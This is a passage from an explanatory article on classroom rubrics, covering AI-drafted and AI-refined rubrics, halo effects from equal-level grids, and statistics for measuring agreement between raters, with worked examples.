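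Suppose next year's class receives an article about sleep along with the assignment, and every student quotes it twice. The question that separated D from G would then put the whole class at level 3 or 4. A model can't predict this from other students' essays. Asking it to imagine the new class's essays is a poor substitute for having them, because Quesen found that when language models wrote supposedly weak answers, the answers were too good.

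A teacher can get the benefit of both by sorting her essays before she reads the AI draft, then checking whether the draft's descriptors separate the piles. In the evidence row from the beginning, level 3 reads "Relevant evidence that supports the claim". Both D and G fit that description, so she would see that the descriptor misses the boundary she and her colleague drew.

### Improving the instructions with scored answers

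Some AI methods use student responses. In *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a language model to write better rubrics by letting it learn from its scoring mistakes. They improved the instructions for writing a rubric rather than editing the rubric directly.

Wang and colleagues used 17,043 student answers to ten short-answer questions, all scored by humans from 0 to 2 or 0 to 3. In each round, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote a rubric and used it to score about 100 answers. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then analyzed the mistakes and proposed new rules for writing rubrics. The rules couldn't mention the content of the question. Wang and colleagues kept the new rules only if the resulting rubric agreed better with human scores on a separate set of answers. They stopped after three failures in a row, and most runs took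 three to seven rounds.

They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. These are the results for four of the questions when the starting instruction was a single sentence asking for a rubric:

| Question | No rubric | First AI rubric | Final AI rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.698 | 0.761 | 0.793 | 0.781 |
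| 5 | 0.690 | 0.421 | 0.670 | 0.689 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.417 | 0.469 | 0.296 |
| 10 | 0.427 | 0.260 | 0.578 | 0.620 |

Wang and colleagues tried three starting instructions on each question, the longest of which was a five-step procedure. Agreement improved in 27 of the 30 cases, with a median gain of 31% over the starting instructions. The final rubrics also outperformed the human-written ones by a median of 7.7%.

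The first AI rubrics are the closest to what a teacher gets from a rubric generator, because the model had seen only the question. In 19 of the 30 cases, they led to worse agreement than giving the model no rubric. This is partly due to the scorer, since the human-written rubrics also led to worse agreement than no rubric on four questions. Stronger models may write better first drafts and follow them more reliably. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to rubrics that suit an AI scorer, with explicit elements and concrete boundaries, and don't claim that the rubrics are better in general.

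They also tested whether rules learned on one question helped with another. The transferred rules beat the starting instructions in 62% to 76% of cases, depending on what those instructions were, but matched the rules learned from answers to the question itself in only 3% to 27%.

The method failed on a question that asked raters to judge how critical a student's stance was. Two of the three starting instructions told the model to list key elements and count them, and later rounds made the counting stricter. With one of these, the number of answers that people scored 0 and the model scored 1 fell from 51 to 9, but the number that people scored 1 and the model scored 0 rose from 11 to 82. A teacher who turns every judgement into a yes-or-no question could make the same mistake.

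Few teachers could run this procedure on their own assignments, because three to seven rounds, plus the separate set for checking, use roughly 500 to 1,000 scored answers to a single question.

### Copying the faults in old scores

Wang and colleagues treat the human scores as correct, so a rubric that reproduces those scores can also reproduce their faults. If the people who scored the essays on starting times favoured long ones regardless of the evidence, the rubric would give short essays higher scores than they did. The stronger model might then propose a rule that the top level needs "developed explanation". This rule would raise agreement with the human scores and would pass the check on the separate set, because the same people scored those essays too.

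Only some scoring faults can get into descriptors derived from student work. If a rater marked down a student he disliked, the essay would look like any other and the model would have no pattern to learn. Such faults only limit how closely any rubric can match the scores. The dangerous faults are tied to something visible in the text, such as length, spelling or elegance. Rezaei and Lovorn's raters gave an elegant essay points for sources it never cited, so their scores would have been poor examples for such a model. Sorting essays into piles carries the same risk if the sorters are swayed by polish.

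The AI method has the advantage of stating its rules in plain language, so a teacher can read them and strike some out. But "developed explanation" sounds reasonable, so she might not notice a problem with it just by reading. To test the rule, she could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the scores to judge the evidence in the essays whose scores it changed.

A safer approach is to let people decide what each disagreement means. Zhao, Fowler and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Supported Grading and Rubric Refinement for Free Response Questions*, did this in several computing courses. They used an AI grader in PrairieLearn, an online assessment platform, to apply existing rubric items to students' answers. They then compared its decisions with human ones and revised the items where the differences exposed unclear wording. They found that even experienced teachers struggle to write items that are both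 specific and easy to interpret.

Suppose a rubric item reads "explains why the loop stops", and a student writes that it stops when the counter reaches 10. The instructor gives credit, but the AI grader doesn't, because the answer leaves out what makes the counter rise. Wang and colleagues' system would count this disagreement as an error by the AI grader. But the instructor can look at the answer and decide that the item needs another clause, or that she was too generous.

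Reviewing only disagreements will miss mistakes that the instructor and the AI grader both make. If both overrate fluent writing, they will give the same inflated score and nobody will check it. An instructor who reviews ten disagreements should therefore also review a few answers on which she and the AI grader agreed, preferably including a fluent one with little content.

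## Why grids with equal numbers of levels can distort scores

A rubric's layout, like its wording, can affect scores. Most rubrics are grids in which every criterion has the same number of levels. Grids are easy to build and read, but Humphry and Heldsinger point out that no theory of learning justifies them. Spelling and paragraphing need not develop in the same number of steps. A team in Western Australia looked for visible differences between children's stories and found six levels of spelling but only three of paragraphing. A five-level grid would have one level too few for spelling and two too many for paragraphing.

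With too few levels, a rater has to give the same score to stories she can see are different. With too many, she has to choose between levels with no real difference to guide her. Humphry and Heldsinger argue that she may then fall back on her overall opinion of the story or start giving the same score for every criterion.

### The halo effect

A halo effect makes scores on separate criteria more alike than the work justifies. The psychologist Edward Thorndike coined the term in 1920, after noticing that raters gave a man similar ratings for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability. Their general impression of him as good or poor seemed to influence every rating.

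Researchers usually name three causes, all involving the rater: a general impression, one feature that stands out, and a failure to tell the traits apart. Humphry and Heldsinger proposed that the design of the rubric can also be a cause.

A child's scores on different criteria should sometimes be similar, since a child who reads a lot may have both a wide vocabulary and a good sense of how stories go. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, distinguish true halo, which comes from real overlap between the criteria, from illusory halo, which comes from errors of judgement. The two are hard to separate because both can produce the same row of 3s.

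Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, studied which features stand out enough to cause a halo. They had 200 trainee primary teachers score stories by sixth-graders learning English, using a rubric with nine criteria and five levels for each. They compared the trainees' scores with experts' scores for the same 34 stories. Among stories that the experts had scored alike on everything else, those with better vocabulary tended to get higher scores from the trainees on seven of the other eight criteria. Spelling also affected seven. The trainees' scores for grammatical complexity depended more on vocabulary and spelling than on grammatical complexity itself.

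Most of the trainees had never assessed English texts. They had also given each story an overall score first, which may have strengthened the effect. Trüb and colleagues found no sign of a halo effect in the experts' scores, even though the experts had used the same five-level scales. The check was indirect, but it suggests that equal levels don't always produce a halo effect.

### Nine scores that moved together

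Humphry and Heldsinger studied Western Australia's annual writing test, in which schoolchildren wrote a story. About 200 trained raters scored about 87,000 stories a year on nine criteria. Seven criteria used the same scale, from 0 to 7, while spelling stopped at 5 and punctuation at 6. Raters first scored one of the nine, an "on-balance" judgement of the whole story, and then scored the other eight.

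Totals could range from 0 to 60, but they clustered around 9, 18 and 27 because many children got the same score, or nearly the same score, on all nine criteria. A child who gets all 1s, all 2s or all 3s has a total of 9, 18 or 27. About 55% of the children had the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. If the remaining scores each differ by one point, the total is within two points of a multiple of nine. At one large high school, about 40% of students had totals from 25 to 29, within two points of 27.

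Good writers tend to do well on most criteria, so we'd expect some of their scores to repeat. The gaps between the peaks in total scores were more suspicious. Suppose a story deserves a 3 on five criteria and a 2 on the other four, for a total of 23. A rater who gives the same score on every criterion will give it a total of either 27 or 18. If this happens often, the test sorts children into three broad groups and reveals little about differences within them.

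The same children's reading and mathematics scores had no such peaks. The peaks also didn't match the average scores of the year groups, so they didn't come from putting younger and older children on one scale. The pattern appeared five years in a row.

### Looking for the cause

Humphry and Heldsinger first suspected that the on-balance judgement caused the pattern, since a rater who has just given a story a 3 overall might go on giving it 3s. To test this, they had 27 raters score 632 stories, with each rater scoring only one criterion, so each story's nine scores came from nine people who didn't know what the others had given. The pattern remained, so they concluded that a general impression wasn't the main cause.

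That conclusion is too strong. The trial rules out raters copying their own earlier scores, but someone who scores only the subject matter still sees the spelling mistakes, and nine people can form the same low opinion of the same story. Rezaei and Lovorn's raters, for example, marked down a complete answer because of its errors.

The next possible cause of the apparent halo was overlapping wording. At level 2, the criterion for form required a beginning and a complication, while the one for text organisation required two or more connected ideas. A story with a beginning and a complication almost always has two connected ideas, so a story that scored 2 for form would almost always score at least 2 for organisation. Humphry and Heldsinger removed overlaps like this one but left most of the criteria with equal numbers of levels. When 20 raters scored 300 stories with the new wording, the apparent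 halo shrank only modestly.

Humphry and Heldsinger also ran two simulations. The simulated scores had the same odd features as the real data when raters tended to repeat themselves, but not when the levels of the criteria lined up and raters had no such tendency. This is evidence against explaining the features simply by children's skills developing in step.

### The rebuilt rubric

The test's English team then wrote a new rubric from about 100 sample stories, without deciding beforehand how many levels each criterion would have. The finished rubric had ten criteria.

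| Levels | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 7 | On-balance judgement, vocabulary, sentence structure |
| 6 | Spelling, ideas |
| 5 | Narrative structure |
| 4 | Characterisation and setting, punctuation within sentences |
| 3 | Paragraphing, punctuation of sentences |

About 200 raters used the new rubric on about 72,000 stories a year. For three years in a row, the totals, now out of 42, formed a smooth curve with one peak. The old pattern had lasted five years before the change, so a difference between the children is very unlikely to explain the new one. Australia later based the marking guide for its national writing test on the new rubric.

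The faulty rubric had higher internal reliability than the new one, about 0.96 compared with about 0.94. Internal reliability is high when the scores on separate criteria tend to rise and fall together. This is usually a good sign, because nine separate judgements that agree are better evidence than one. But the scores also agree perfectly when a rater makes a single judgement and records it nine times.

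A related index, Cronbach's alpha, makes the effect easy to calculate. For *k* criteria on the same scale whose scores have an average correlation of *r*, it is approximately

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With nine criteria, internal reliability is 0.93 if the average correlation between scores on the criteria is 0.6, and 0.97 if it is 0.8. A halo effect can cause that whole increase without anyone judging a story more accurately. A school that chose between the two rubrics by internal reliability alone would pick the wrong one.

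An earlier study gave Humphry and Heldsinger better evidence for the new rubric. Twenty judges each looked at about 100 pairs of stories and decided which story in each pair was better. The researchers turned these choices into a scale, which correlated at 0.921 with the rubric scores. This strongly supports the total scores, but it is much weaker evidence for the scores on separate criteria, because the judges only compared whole stories. Humphry and Heldsinger give no such figure for the old rubric, so the correlation doesn't show that the new one was an improvement.

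### Was it the number of levels?

Humphry and Heldsinger attribute the change mainly to dropping the equal numbers of levels, but the team changed other things at the same time. The old level descriptors came from the state's general descriptions of how children progress, and the new ones came from real stories. The team also replaced broad criteria such as "subject matter" and "purpose and audience" with narrower ones such as paragraphing, and split punctuation into two criteria. Any of these changes could have helped raters judge the criteria separately.

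The rewording trial partly answers this objection, because removing overlap had little effect. But the trial didn't test descriptors written from sample stories in a grid with equal levels, so the new wording could still account for much of the improvement.

The smooth curve is also a problem as evidence, because unequal numbers of levels can remove the peaks even when raters are no better at telling the criteria apart. Imagine a rater with a complete halo effect, who forms one opinion of a story and scores every criterion equally far up its scale. If three criteria are each scored from 0 to 3, her totals can only be 0, 3, 6 or 9. If they are instead scored from 0 to 2, from 0 to 3 and from 0 to 4, the highest total is still 9, but the three scores go up at different points as her opinion of a story rises, so her totals can be any whole number from 0 to 9.

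Unequal levels would therefore smooth out the totals even if they didn't reduce halo. Humphry and Heldsinger say that scoring patterns and raters' comments pointed to more independent judgements, but they don't report how far the correlations between criteria fell. As a rough guess, if their reliability figures behaved like Cronbach's alpha, the average correlation would have dropped from about 0.73 to about 0.61. That would be a real improvement, though scores on different criteria would still be quite similar.

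Smoother totals are useful in themselves to a testing programme because they separate children whom the old rubric grouped together, but they don't help a teacher decide whether to reteach paragraphing. To test whether unequal levels would help her, researchers would need to assign raters at random to equal or unequal levels, keep the criteria and wording as similar as possible, and compare the correlations between criteria on the same stories. Humphry and Heldsinger acknowledge that they haven't shown that their findings hold for other rubrics, though they saw a similar excess of repeated scores in several other Australian programmes.

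### One rater or several

Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, used the same 0 to 3 range for every scale and varied who did the scoring. Six groups of 40 raters scored 2,000 expository essays by seventh-graders. Four groups each scored a single trait: development of ideas, organisation, voice or conventions (spelling, grammar and the like). The fifth group scored all four traits, and the sixth gave one holistic score. Two raters from each group scored every essay, and the researchers added their scores together.

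If the traits resembled each other only because good writers are good at several things, it shouldn't matter whether the scores came from the same people. These are the correlations between traits:

| Traits | Separate raters for each trait | Same raters for all traits |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
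| Organisation and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Organisation and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Every correlation was 0.12 to 0.17 higher when the same raters scored all four traits. The journal version, *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, calls this increase illusory halo. The researchers didn't assign raters to groups at random, and the raters who scored all four traits were older on average. But the groups had reached similar levels of agreement with expert scores in training, so the age difference is unlikely to explain the result.

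This conflicts with Humphry and Heldsinger's view that the rater's general impression was not the main problem. In Western Australia, the pattern persisted when a different person rated each criterion, but in the study by Lai and colleagues, this change clearly weakened the correlations. Equal numbers of levels can't explain that difference, because both sets of raters used the same 0–3 scales.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Humphry and Heldsinger reported that the pattern persisted but not how strong it still was. The correlations could have fallen as much as they did for Lai and colleagues and still left many repeated scores. Lai and colleagues also found, much as in Western Australia, that even scores from separate raters depended on each other in a way that the four traits didn't account for, which they called "somewhat odd". They suggested investigating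 whether other features of an essay affect raters who are scoring only one trait. Such an effect would explain the remaining pattern in both studies. Equal numbers of levels might also contribute, but Lai and colleagues couldn't have detected this because they never varied the number of levels.

Together, these findings may mean that having one person score every criterion adds some halo effect, and that using a different rater for each criterion removes only that part. It is still unclear how much of the remaining halo effect comes from giving every criterion the same number of levels.

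Lai and colleagues also found that, even without halo from shared raters, the scores distinguished at best two qualities, conventions and everything else, which had an estimated correlation of 0.85. If organisation and voice can't be told apart in a set of essays, changing the number of levels for each won't help, and merging the two rows would be more honest.

### Equal levels in AI drafts

Rubric generators generally have the teacher choose one number of levels for all criteria. The Canvas form described by the College for Creative Studies has a single field for the number of ratings, and Microsoft has the teacher choose a single scale before entering any criteria. Teachers using LessonUp, a lesson-building platform, also choose the number of performance levels. In Blackboard's generator, teachers set the numbers of rows and columns, according to Anthology's *Create or Generate Rubrics*,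 and a new rubric made there by hand starts as a four-by-four grid.

A rubric can have the same number of levels for every criterion even when nobody asks for that. In an example from Padlet's *Rubric builder*, the teacher asks for a fifth-grade essay rubric with categories for organisation, syntax and thesis statement. The request doesn't mention levels, but the resulting rubric has four for each criterion.

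The equal grid is older than AI rubric tools. Humphry and Heldsinger called it typical in 2014, and RubiStar, an older website for making rubrics, had almost 1.5 million unique visits in the 2011–12 school year. The software doesn't always require equal numbers of levels, either. Google's *Create or reuse a rubric for an assignment* gives a limit of ten levels for each criterion, which suggests that criteria can have different numbers of levels.

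AI-drafted grids may distort scores as the Western Australian one did, but this is an inference. The teachers who tried MagicSchool's generator rated the clarity of its levels 4.1 out of 5 on average, but they used the rubric on only one sample program, so Riahi and colleagues couldn't have seen whether scores in different rows were correlated across a class.

The wording of MagicSchool's brick-wall rubric gives some reason to expect such distortion. Nearly every "Proficient" cell contains the word "minor," so a teacher who thinks a program has minor problems can give it a 3 in every row. Some rows also overlap. Errors in brick size count against a student under both brick block design and the wall's visual accuracy, and reusable blocks count under both decomposition and code reusability.

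Most of the Western Australian criteria had eight levels, however, while AI drafts usually have four. With fewer levels, raters have fewer they can't tell apart, so they may feel less pressure to repeat scores. Too few levels could still be a problem for a criterion such as spelling.

In a classroom, the distortion would probably be too small to see on a graph but large enough to affect a decision. The argument rubric has four rows scored from 1 to 4, so a teacher who gives the same score in every row can only produce totals of 4, 8, 12 or 16. Suppose the advanced class requires 13 points. A student who deserves three 3s and a 4 should get in, but if the teacher gives her all 3s, she gets 12 and doesn't qualify.

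A teacher can avoid some of this by asking how many levels she can tell apart in each row. A row on answering objections has three obvious levels: the essay mentions no objection, mentions one without answering it, or answers one. A generator set to four levels has to add a fourth, perhaps for an objection that is "partially addressed". In Canvas, the teacher can open that criterion and delete the extra level.

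Removing a level can also change how much the row counts. In the rebuilt Western Australian rubric, paragraphing is worth at most 2 points and vocabulary at most 6, so paragraphing has a third of vocabulary's weight. If the teacher scores the objections row from 1 to 3 and the others from 1 to 4, objections will count for less. If she doesn't want that, she can make the three levels worth 1, 2.5 and 4 points.

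She can use a spreadsheet to check whether her scores are moving together. Sheppard (2019), in *Checking Your Analytic Performance Rubrics for a Halo Effect*, did this with 122 rubrics from ten terms of an English course in which students led discussions. The strongest correlation between any two of the five criteria was 0.34, between the student's introduction and how easy the student was to understand. Sheppard concluded that halo wasn't a serious problem in these scores, and resolved to ignore comprehensibility when judging introductions. The check takes one formula for each pair of columns, but Sheppard recommends at least 50 rubrics, more than a single class can usually supply.

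The teacher can't tell from a high correlation whether the halo is true or illusory. She can learn more by scoring evidence for the whole class, then going back to the first essay to score objections, instead of finishing each essay before starting the next. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, an article about admissions to an occupational therapy course, calls this horizontal scoring and cites research in which it reduced halo. By the time she returns to an essay, she is less likely to remember the score she gave it, though she will still see its spelling mistakes.

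## Measuring agreement between raters

A teacher who compares her own columns of scores may discover a halo effect, but she won't learn whether a colleague would have given the same scores. Checking this requires two people to score the same essays without seeing each other's results. Several statistics summarise how well the two sets of scores match, and the same scores can look excellent on one and mediocre on another.

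Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, objects to reporting a figure for "interrater reliability" without specifying what kind of statistic it is. Some statistics measure consensus, or how often raters give the same score. Others measure consistency, or whether raters' scores rise and fall together even if one rater is stricter. Raters can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

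### Forty essays and two teachers

In this made-up example, teachers A and B each scored 40 essays using the original evidence row. Level 3 in that row is "Relevant evidence that supports the claim", and level 2 is "Some evidence that partly supports the claim".

| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | B gives 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A gives 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
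| A gives 3 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 16 |
| A gives 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 13 | 16 | 7 | 40 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same score from both teachers. Those essays lie on the diagonal, so exact agreement here is (3 + 7 + 9 + 5) / 40, or 60%. Stemler gives 70% as a typical guideline. Exact agreement is easy to explain, but it doesn't account for agreement by chance, and it treats a one-level disagreement the same as a three-level one.

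Adjacent agreement counts scores that are identical or one level apart. Here it is 100%, but that means little on a four-level scale, where most possible pairs of scores are within one level of each other. Stemler would be surprised by a figure below 90% on such a scale. If A and B had assigned their scores at random, each keeping the same total at each level, they would still have been within one level on about 77% of the essays.

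Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, then

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Multiplying the two teachers' shares for each level and adding the products gives *p*ₑ. A and B each give a 3 to 16 of the 40 essays, so by chance they would both give a 3 to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the essays. The sum for all four levels is 0.3025. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.3025) / (1 − 0.3025), or about 0.43, which means the teachers achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

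Kappa also treats all disagreements as equally serious, and it depends heavily on how common each level is. Suppose that on an easier assignment each teacher gives 38 essays a 3 and two essays a 2, but they choose different essays for the 2s. They agree on 90% of the essays, yet kappa is about −0.05, because two people who give nearly everyone a 3 would agree that often by chance. Stemler therefore warns against comparing kappas from different studies unless each level is equally common in both.

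Quadratic weighted kappa, which Wang and colleagues used to measure AI scoring, penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. A difference of one level has a penalty of 1, two levels 4, and three levels 9. The statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. A and B disagree by one level on 16 essays, which gives an average penalty of 0.40 per essay. Random scoring with the same totals would give an average of 1.59. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.40 / 1.59, or about 0.75.

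Weighted kappa is much higher than 0.43, mostly because the teachers never confuse a weak essay with a strong one. But if a student needs a 3 rather than a 2 to skip a remedial lesson, a difference of one level is the one that matters.

### Finding the descriptor to repair

The table is more useful to the teachers than any of these figures. Of the 16 disagreements, two are between levels 1 and 2, nine between 2 and 3, and five between 3 and 4. The boundary between 2 and 3 is the obvious one to revise. The teachers probably disagree there because the wording requires them to decide whether evidence supports a claim or only "partly" supports it. If they had agreed on those nine essays, exact agreement would have been 82.5%.

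A boundary can also have more disagreements because more essays lie near it. Both teachers placed 25 essays at level 2 or 3, and they disagreed about 36% of them. They disagreed about 26% of the 19 essays they both placed at level 3 or 4, and 17% of the 12 they both placed at level 1 or 2. The middle boundary is still the worst, but not by enough to rule out a problem with the boundary between levels 3 and 4. Before changing any words, the teachers should reread the nine essays they disagreed about at levels 2 and 3. If most of them contain family anecdotes, a better synonym for "partly" won't help, and the row needs a rule about anecdotes.

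Forty essays is also a small sample. An approximate standard error for kappa is

√(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) / *n*) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *n* is the number of essays. Here it is about 0.11. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an approximate 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.64. Landis and Koch's widely used labels, which Stemler quotes, call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and anything higher substantial. The teachers' result is compatible with substantial agreement and with something well short of moderate.

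This makes it hard to prove that a repair worked. If the teachers rewrite the row and try it on 40 new essays, kappa would have to rise by about 0.3 before they could confidently rule out chance. A smaller rise would still be welcome, especially if there were fewer disagreements between 2 and 3, but it could be due to chance. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take 160 essays.

### When one teacher is stricter

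A and B are about equally strict. A gave the higher score in nine of their disagreements and B in seven. By contrast, the two teachers in the earlier example of the "convincing" row ranked 30 essays identically but gave different scores to 17 of them, and the same teacher gave the higher score every time.

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two raters' scores measures consistency, so it doesn't reflect differences in strictness. If one teacher always scored exactly one level below the other, their scores would never agree but would correlate perfectly.

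The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the essays. For A and B, the variance between essays is about 0.61 and the leftover variance, from the teachers' disagreements, is about 0.20, so the intraclass correlation is 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.20), or about 0.75. One version counts differences in the teachers' strictness as error and another leaves them out, so a report needs to state which version it used.

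| Statistic | 40 essays, unclear boundary | 30 essays, one stricter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 43% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Correlation | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Intraclass correlation, strictness counted | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Intraclass correlation, strictness left out | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The pair with less exact agreement has the higher correlation. McKeown and Lenarcic Biss (2018), in *HEQCO's Guide to Developing Valid and Reliable Rubrics*, call coefficients from 0.7 to 0.79 acceptable and those from 0.8 to 0.89 strong. Agreement between two teachers who gave different scores to more than half the essays would therefore count as strong if measured by correlation, while both pairs' agreement would count as weak if measured by kappa.

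Like the ordinary correlation, the intraclass correlation falls when the essays are similar in quality. If A and B disagreed just as much about a class whose essays varied only a third as much, their intraclass correlation would drop from 0.75 to about 0.50. The intraclass correlation is also as uncertain as kappa in small samples. Ekvall Hansson, Svensson and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement of Rubrics for Assessment of Scientific Writing*, had three raters score 37 master's theses and found an intraclass correlation of 0.76, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.87.

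Differences in strictness are common even among experienced teachers. For *How Raters Differ*, Sollerman had six of them score 74 students' spoken mathematics from Swedish national tests, using shared rubrics for reasoning, communication and method. Exact agreement was low and adjacent agreement only modest. Many of the differences were systematic, with some teachers scoring students higher than others did. The teachers were nevertheless confident in their scores, so a teacher's confidence is a poor substitute for a second rater.

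The right statistic depends on what the school will do with the scores. Stemler points out that if one judge is consistently two points harsher, adding two points to that judge's scores corrects the difference. This only works if the judges also spread their scores equally widely. Ranking students for a prize requires little more than consistency. But if a teacher tells a student "your evidence is a 2, so revise it", the score on that rubric row has to be right, so the relevant statistic is exact agreement or kappa.

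### Students, raters and tasks

All the statistics so far concern one set of essays on one topic. Generalizability theory extends the idea behind the intraclass correlation to several sources of variation at once. Suppose every student writes on several topics and several raters score every essay. An analysis of variance can then estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source:

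- Students: some are better at using evidence than others. This is the part the teacher wants to measure.
- Tasks: some topics are harder for everyone.
- Raters: some are stricter with everyone.
- Students and tasks in combination: a student may have plenty to write about school starting times but little about phones.
- Students and raters in combination: a rater may be unusually hard on a particular student's style.
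- Whatever is left, including one-off lapses of attention.

If the aim is only to rank students who all did the same tasks for the same raters, the difficulty of the tasks and the strictness of the raters cancel out. The remaining sources determine the generalizability coefficient, which is

*S* / (*S* + *ST*/*t* + *SR*/*r* + *E*/(*tr*)),

where *S* is the variance between students, *ST* and *SR* are the variances for students combined with tasks and with raters, *E* is the remainder, *t* is the number of tasks and *r* is the number of raters. Invented but plausible values are 0.40 for *S*, 0.30 for *ST*, 0.05 for *SR* and 0.25 for *E*.

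| Essays per student | Raters per essay | Readings per student | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.68 |

Adding tasks helps more here because it shrinks the large *ST* term, whereas adding raters shrinks the small *SR* term. Both shrink the remainder. Even an unlimited number of raters couldn't push the coefficient for a single essay above 0.57, because they would all be scoring the student on one topic, which may or may not suit that student. Adding tasks would lose its advantage if *SR* were larger than *ST*, as it might be with untrained raters and a vague rubric. When raters know the rubric well, *SR* is usually smaller than *ST* because they are all reading the same text.

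With these values, two raters' scores on the same essays would correlate at 0.70, which meets the usual standard. But a student's score on that one essay would have a coefficient of only 0.40 as a measure of how well she uses evidence in general. Agreement between raters supports the first link in Kane's chain, from the essay to its score, but gives almost no support to the next, from that score to the student's likely score on similar tasks.

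*A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) describes a study in which Boulet and colleagues analysed 61,497 ratings of patient notes written by 6,225 medical graduates. Disagreement between raters made up 76% of the variance in a pilot, but only 12% after the programme doubled the length of rater training. Reddy and Andrade credit the training, though the pilot and the full study may also have differed in other ways.

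Boulet and colleagues found a generalizability coefficient of 0.71 and a dependability coefficient of 0.65, which is lower because it also counts differences in rater strictness and case difficulty as error. The dependability coefficient is the relevant one when candidates have to reach a fixed standard, because a strict rater may fail a candidate who would otherwise have passed.

### What reviews of rubrics have found

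Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review, *The use of scoring rubrics*, is one of the two usual starting points for the evidence on rubrics. Rezaei and Lovorn cite it for the finding that teachers score more reliably with a rubric than without one. According to their summary, most researchers reported exact or adjacent agreement, probably because both are easy to calculate. Raters were more consistent with themselves than with one another, with coefficients of about 0.70 for the same rater scoring twice. McKeown and Lenarcic Biss, citing the same review, add that scores are more reliable when all students do the same task than when students can adapt the assignment to their interests.

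Reddy and Andrade covered 20 studies from universities and colleges. The agreement in them varies widely, partly because the researchers measured different things:

| Study | Who scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Forgette-Giroux | A professor and 100 students assessing their own portfolios | 75% agreement |
| Dunbar and colleagues | Two of the researchers, scoring 100 speeches | Intraclass correlations of 0.82 to 0.97 for the criteria and 0.96 for the whole scale |
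| Oakleaf | 25 raters in groups of five, scoring 75 pieces of work on information skills | Kappa of 0.41 |

The speech rubric was not necessarily twice as good as Oakleaf's. Dunbar and colleagues reported consistency among raters who were researchers on the project, while Oakleaf reported consensus among raters who weren't. Her groups also reached different levels of agreement with the same rubric, so its wording alone can't explain the differences.

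There is much less evidence on validity. Most of the studies didn't describe how the rubric was developed. Among those that used rubrics to study teaching and learning, only two reported on the rubric's validity or reliability. Reddy and Andrade found four papers that discussed validity, and three of those dealt with whether the language and content suited the students. None had established whether the criteria matched the subject, covered the intended skill or predicted performance on related work. Moskal and Leydens had recommended asking those questions ten years earlier. Reddy and Andrade looked only at higher education, almost entirely in the United States, so the record in schools may differ.

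### Agreement on the wrong score

Agreement statistics compare raters with each other, so they improve when all the raters make the same mistake. The Western Australian grid had this kind of problem, since it had higher internal reliability than the rubric that replaced it.

Rezaei and Lovorn's experiment with two essays on globalisation shows how raters can share a mistake even when the rubric is explicit. One essay was elegant but cited no sources and didn't properly answer the question about globalisation. The other was full of errors but cited a variety of proper sources and answered the question. On the 15-point row for supporting the argument and citing sources, the elegant essay averaged 8.65 and the other averaged 9.29, a difference of only about two-thirds of a point. On the 25-point row for answering the question, the elegant essay averaged 18.15 and the other averaged 16.05.

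The number of sources in an essay is a matter of fact, so a rater who compared the text with the citation row should have noticed that there were none. At least one rater also seems not to have read the row closely, since the highest citation score was 22 out of 15.

The rubric didn't bring the raters closer together. Each rater scored an essay out of 100 without the rubric and then scored it again with the rubric. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores spread around their average, rose in all four groups of raters:

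| Raters and essay | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Education students, elegant essay | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| Education students, essay with errors | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Business students, elegant essay | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Business students, essay with errors | 12.6 | 14.9 |

Rezaei and Lovorn measured agreement by the standard deviation of the raters' scores, which they had hoped would be below 5. They chose it because a correlation shows only whether raters rank work in the same order, and they wanted to know whether raters agreed on how well an essay met the criteria.

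This result conflicts with the general finding that rubrics improve reliability, but it may be less damaging than it looks. Without a rubric, people often give a decent-looking essay something in the 70s out of habit. Adding up five rows breaks that habit, and the scores also fell by 9 to 14 points on average. The wider spread could partly reflect raters no longer clustering around a conventional grade. Even so, a student's mark depended heavily on who read the essay. With the rubric, education students gave the essay with errors anything from 12 to 98.

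### Using the scale to justify a score

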